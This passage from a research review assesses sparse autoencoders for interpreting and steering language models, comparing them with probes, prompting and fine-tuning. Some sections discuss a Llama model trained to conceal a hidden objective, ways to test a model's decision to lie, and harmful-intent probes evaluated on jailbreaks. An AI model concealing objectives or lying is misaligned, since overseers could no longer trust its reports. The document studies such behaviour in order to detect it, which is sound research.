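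Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that steering several latents together can have effects that steering any one of them does not. In Qwen, they turned down three latents with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Turning down any one left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but turning down all three at the same setting filled them with placeholder text. Their strict detector flagged 7 of 72 such replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they distorted the activations by the same amount in random directions. The latents' labels have no apparent connection to recipes. The finding is relevant to Berg and colleagues' main result, which also came from steering several latents at once.

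Researchers can choose latents by their activity instead of their labels. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up a comparison of 3,573 pairs of replies from a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to conceal an objective. In each pair, one reply concealed the objective and the other confessed it, and 43 latents were consistently more active during concealment. The post associates two of them with appreciative deflection and boilerplate self-description. These two may be useful signs of concealment in this model, but they could equally track the style in which it learned to conceal things.

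### Why grammar and the calendar were easier

The inputs explain part of the difference. "The nurse" and "The nurses" differ only in number, so when swapping latent values changes the verb, little besides number can explain the change. Known and unknown names also differ in spelling, frequency and the facts attached to them. None of these studies tested deception by comparing a lie with the same sentence told truthfully.

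The outputs are also easier to score. Agreement involves a choice between two verb forms, and calendar arithmetic has a correct answer that anyone can work out. The studies of deception and experience relied on language models or researchers to judge the replies. New test material is easier to produce as well. Che and Li could write dozens of new noun groups, but few people would agree on a hundred new examples of deception.

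How researchers chose the latents also matters. Marks and colleagues annotated latents by their role in a computation, and Che and Li tested 147 of them together. The entity latents came from a search based on activity, and Che and Li tested each one alone. The better result for grammar may partly reflect the use of a large set. Testing single agreement latents, or a large set of entity latents, would separate the effect of set size from that of the task's simplicity. Pythia-70M is also a thousand times smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and probably has fewer alternative routes to an answer.

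Some of these advantages could carry over to studying deception. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, a researcher could keep the model's reply the same and change only the side that the prompt secretly assigns to it, so that "I am a Liberal" would be true in one version and false in the other. Latents whose activations differed between the versions would at least not be responding to the wording of the reply. Swapping their natural values between the versions just before the model answers would show whether they affect its decision to lie.

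## Would a simpler method, or another dictionary, have found the same thing?

Most searches for latents start from labelled examples, such as known and unknown names or refused and answered requests. A researcher with such labels can also train a probe, compute a dense direction, or describe the desired behaviour in the prompt. If one of these works equally well, the SAE wasn't needed. Another SAE trained on the same model may also divide the same activity differently, so it might not lead to the same finding.

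### Detecting a concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. For each task, they chose up to 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. As baselines, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations.

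With so many dictionaries to choose from, an SAE probe could score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. An SAE probe did best on the validation data in 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also did not help on average when training examples were few, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

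SAE probes lost much of their apparent advantage when the baselines improved. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only one token. Once the baselines included a probe that could combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. The project post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern. The researchers were unlikely to be prejudiced against SAEs, since two of them had helped to build Gemma Scope and to find the entity latents.

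In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to safety refusal. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. The test included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. A dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999. No probe on a single latent fit even the training prompts well. Probes on about 20 latents did, but they were slightly worse than the dense probe on the new prompts.

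Yeo and colleagues tested a similar probe on jailbreaks but did not include harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues included them, so their result is better evidence that the activations still contain information about harm when a request is disguised. However, their score combines all the test prompts, including those on which the jailbreak failed.

A latent has an advantage over a probe because it isn't trained on the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a Gemma Scope latent that was active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled grammatical in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and much more often than an ordinary probe. The ordinary probe had also exposed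 some labelling errors, so the SAE wasn't essential for noticing the problem.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares ways of making a model mention a given concept while it answers an unrelated request. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

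$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c}+\dfrac{1}{i}+\dfrac{1}{f}}$$

AxBench's steering test gives each reply three scores, and a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0, so a method can't make up for broken text by mentioning the concept more. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAE steering on this test. In AxBench's detection test, four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, also beat the SAE.

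Arad and colleagues closed part of the gap by keeping only latents with a strong effect on output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, closed more of it by replacing the machine-written labels. They matched Gemma Scope latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. Their steering scores on several forums came close to the published score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but stayed below the score for prompting.

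This is good evidence that poor labels explain part of AxBench's result, but weaker evidence that SAEs steer as well as fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so they tested concepts that the dictionary contained, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

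Even successful steering can have drawbacks, as O'Brien and colleagues found with refusal. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that picks latents and steering strengths from a written description. They asked Llama models to answer 171 exam questions from MMLU in 14 styles, such as humorous, formal or misleading. A language model scored each reply's style match and coherence, each out of 5.

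| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no style requested | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no style requested | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. Steering clearly did damage, but prompting barely changed the style of the 70B model's replies, so little harm would be expected from it. A fairer comparison would strengthen the prompts and weaken the steering until both changed the style by the same amount. The study also had no dense direction as a baseline, so the damage could come from strong steering in general rather than from SAE latents.

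*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that some dense directions that detect a concept suppress it when used for steering. A researcher who replaces a latent with a dense direction therefore still needs to test the direction's effect.

### Looking for latents inside steering vectors

If dense directions and latents capture the same concepts, an SAE should break a concept's steering vector into latents that include the one for that concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this for 950 concepts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using four ways of making steering vectors and five layers. The expected latent was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four. Picking 20 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents at random would find the expected one for about one concept. No combination of method and layer did significantly better than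 chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the expected latents.

The result might seem to show that latents and steering vectors have nothing in common, but the SAE itself can cause such a failure. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why an encoder misreads these vectors. As before, write $c$ for the constant part of an activation and $u$ for the part that depends on the text. The encoder learns a constant $b_j$ that roughly cancels the effect of $c$ on latent $j$:

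$$w_j\cdot(c+u)+b_j \approx w_j\cdot u, \qquad b_j \approx -\,w_j\cdot c$$

Subtraction cancels the constant part of a steering vector $v = u_1 - u_2$, but the encoder still adds the bias $b_j$, so a latent with a large $b_j$ will look active whatever the vector represents. Mayne and colleagues built a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE. The top latent had a value of 95.0, and the same latent had a value of 89.1 for a vector of zeros.

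SAEs also can't give a latent a negative value, although the difference between two sets of prompts should contain many negative values. Of the latents that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51% were more active on the set that the vector pushes away from. The encoder set these to zero. It could also wrongly activate another latent that points in nearly the opposite direction. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets separately and subtracting afterwards, which is close to how most searches for latents already work.

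These problems could account for much of Shukla's low recovery rate if the test used the ordinary encoder. Missing latents and wrong labels would lower it too. A steering vector also isn't a unique target, since *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that changing a vector in perpendicular directions can preserve 95–100% of its effect. If a latent and a dense direction both change refusal, that is evidence that refusal can be controlled in that part of the model, but not that the two represent the same thing.

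*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the encoder problem by training small SAEs on the steering vectors. A filter for directions that were readable and relevant to the dataset kept 36 of the SAEs' directions and 13 of an equal number of randomly chosen steering vectors, so the SAEs supplied more useful candidates. But in five of the seven cases where any random vectors passed the filter, they beat a simple difference of averages, so some of the method's success came from the filter.

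### Finding a concept nobody named

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Detection and steering start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. They think SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A probe can't answer such questions directly, because someone has to choose which concept to train it to detect.

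In their own project, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was for question marks, and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They doubt that they would have noticed this with probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar dataset flaw using either a latent or a probe. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text more often ended with a full stop. They could see this from a latent for punctuation, and also from an ordinary probe when they looked at which of 2.8 million tokens of other text it scored highest. A dictionary still has the advantage of offering many separate candidates, while a probe combines everything useful into one direction.

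The entity latents fit Peng and colleagues' argument less well than they might seem to, because Ferrando and colleagues had labelled the names as known or unknown before they searched, so they were looking for a concept they had already chosen. In the later tests by Che and Li, Brzezinka and Vicentino, dense directions and probes generally did at least as well as latents. The dictionary contributed more in the search for wrong answers, where the best latent responded to ordinary statements that something is undisclosed, a meaning the labels did not contain. A probe trained on wrong answers might have mixed that meaning with everything else that predicts a mistake.

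Refusal provides a better case for SAEs, although researchers found the main refusal direction and Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal without using one. When Lee and colleagues looked for what could make Gemma refuse a request about a bacterium, their dictionary search returned infectious disease, which nobody had proposed. With a labelled contrast, they would have had to guess that concept first and collect examples of it. Once the search has turned up the concept, a dense direction for it would be a good way to check the result.

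### Why dictionaries disagree

Training an SAE rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and many different dictionaries can achieve both. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. Patrick Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single correct set of features that any good dictionary would recover. Changing an SAE's width or sparsity also changes the features it learns. A wider dictionary might replace one feature for animals with separate ones for dogs, birds and fish, which researchers call splitting.

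David Chanin and colleagues studied a less obvious problem called absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one's job. Suppose that a model represents "animal" along a direction $a$ and adds a direction $b$ when the animal is a dog. Text about dogs then produces $a+b$. Two dictionaries can reconstruct everything perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latents active on cats | Latents active on dogs | Sparsity cost for dogs |
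|---|---|---|---|
| Directions $a$ and $b$ | $a$ | $a$ and $b$ | $2\lambda$ |
| Directions $a$ and $a+b$ | $a$ | $a+b$ | $\lambda$ |

Training favours the second dictionary because it uses one fewer latent for dogs. Its "animal" latent is active on cats, birds and fish but not on dogs, and a researcher looking at its top examples would not notice the gap. Ablating this latent would not change the model's representation of dogs as animals. The researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the concept for dogs, when the dictionary has only moved it to another latent. Absorption may be one reason why the unknown-entity latents were inactive on so many new songs, but nobody has tested this.

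Kantamneni and colleagues found that a Gemma Scope latent for "living room" detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the text into French. The latent did not activate at all on the French phrase. Its label was correct for the texts it was based on but too broad as a description of the latent.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured splitting with sentences whose tense, voice, sentiment and subject area they controlled. Most latents tracked only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. Probes kept improving until they used at least ten latents. Steering a single latent still tended to change several concepts, so a latent that seems specific to one concept when a model reads text may affect others when a researcher steers it. When the correlation between two concepts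 in the training sentences was above 0.5, most methods, including ordinary probes, became worse at separating them. Familiarity and fame are probably correlated in web text too, so neither an SAE nor a dense direction is sure to separate them.

On average across the 113 classification tasks, dictionary width made little difference, while less sparse dictionaries worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen could steer with both sparse and less sparse dictionaries. But an individual latent can disappear when the dictionary changes, even if the average over many concepts stays the same, and most of the findings in the earlier sections concern individual latents or small sets of them.

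### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, so it could in principle have recovered every direction. Some of these researchers had also worked on the search for reasoning latents in the R1-based Llama model.

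When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these designs matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much rarer than others, as features in real text probably are. The most common appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. So an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still miss most of the features. A dictionary trained on web text may likewise lack latents for things that are common mainly in chats, such as the moment before a refusal.

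### Trained and random models

Readable labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They scored readability much as Wang and colleagues did, by how well a machine-written description predicted where each latent was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the trained versions scored higher in the smallest models.

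A random network can't have learned anything about deception or unfamiliar names, but its activations still reflect the input word. A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe, so it scores well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. So a label that covers many different words is better evidence of learning than a label for one word, although neither is evidence that the latent affects behaviour.

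Korznikov and colleagues applied a different control to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They left the language models intact and made parts of the SAEs random. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another, the encoder weights. A third version let the decoder directions move, but only while they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows two of the results. The editing test measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

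| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version that stayed near its random start also scored almost as well as the trained SAEs on readability (0.87, compared with 0.90) and on detecting a concept with one latent (0.69, compared with 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

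"Random" is a generous description of that version, however. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction, training can change it to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, $r$ is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so the new direction can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. By chance it would be about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. The SAEs with fully random parts did worse at reconstruction and editing, so the trained dictionaries do contain something useful.

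The editing result still matters for findings about groups of latents. The test involves learning which of tens of thousands of latents to swap, and a large enough selection can carry the right information even when the individual directions are poor. Che and Li compared the agreement latents with random sets from the same dictionary, which doesn't show whether an equally good set could be found in a partly random dictionary. If it could, the agreement set would still carry the behaviour, but there would be less reason to think its latents are the model's own units.

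### Chat models and the changes in Gemma Scope 2

An SAE trained on a base model can work well on the chat model by one measure and badly by another. Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model SAEs barely harmed the chat model's predictions. But prediction error is averaged over all tokens, and the information needed for refusal may affect few of them. Smith and colleagues noted that even Gemma Scope's chat SAEs had been trained on web text formatted as user prompts, without the model's own replies. When they trained these SAEs further on chats, single latents became much better at detecting harmful intent, but the improvement closed only about half of the gap to a dense probe.

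They also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to see how much information was missing. On familiar kinds of prompt, using the original Gemma Scope reconstruction lowered AUROC by only about 0.002. On new kinds, it lowered AUROC by 0.048, and the extra chat training reduced this drop only to 0.039. The missing information was therefore hard to notice until the prompts changed. Its absence also limits what any search through those latents could find.

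Gemma Scope 2 adds SAEs trained on chat models' own replies and also addresses two other known flaws. One is absorption, which it tries to reduce with a Matryoshka loss that requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. In the dog example, a small part that contains an "animal" latent but no dog latent has to use "animal" for dogs too, so "animal" is less likely to stop activating on dogs. Korznikov and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE recovered few of the artificial features, but those features occurred independently of one another, so the test provides little evidence about absorption.

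The other change discourages latents that are active on a large share of all tokens, which are often hard to interpret. Gemma Scope's original penalty depends only on the total number of active latents. If $p_j$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $j$ is active, two latents at 10% cost the same as one at 20% and one that is never active. Smith and colleagues had tested a penalty that grows faster for common latents:

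$$\lambda\sum_j p_j\left(1+\frac{p_j}{p_0}\right)$$

With $p_0$ set to 10%, the penalty is $0.4\lambda$ for the two latents at 10% and $0.6\lambda$ for the single latent at 20%. In the reported experiments, this penalty removed most of the very common latents with little loss of accuracy. Gemma Scope 2 also uses a penalty on frequency, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

The suite offers dictionaries in a range of widths and sparsities for four layers of each model. Outsiders can therefore check whether a latent found in a dictionary of 262,000 latents has a counterpart in one of 16,000, without training their own dictionaries. These changes should make new searches more reliable, but someone would have to repeat the earlier searches for findings made with the older dictionaries to benefit.

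### What a finding would need to report

A claim about a latent should come with a baseline that doesn't use the SAE but has the same labels, tokens and amount of tuning. For detection, the baseline should be a probe, tested on new kinds of input. For steering, the baselines should be a dense direction and a prompt, compared at settings that change the behaviour by the same amount. Otherwise, a method could look harmless only because it had no effect. If the baseline does as well, the finding may still be correct, but the researcher can't credit the dictionary with it. For a claim to have discovered an unexpected concept, someone should instead collect new examples of the concept and test it without the SAE.

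The researcher should also repeat the search in a second dictionary for the same model, ideally one with a different seed or width. Finding a similar decoder direction is useful, but it matters more that the new latents pass the same behavioural test. If one latent in the first dictionary corresponds to several in the second, the researcher should test those several as a group. If the search finds no counterpart, the original effect still stands, but there is more reason to doubt that the latent is a natural part of the model.

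If an effect appears only when steering pushes the model's activations far outside their normal range, testing it with a dense direction and a second dictionary is not enough, because both can reproduce an artefact of strong steering. A report should therefore give the latent's natural range and the effect of changing it within that range, preferably by swapping values between matched inputs.
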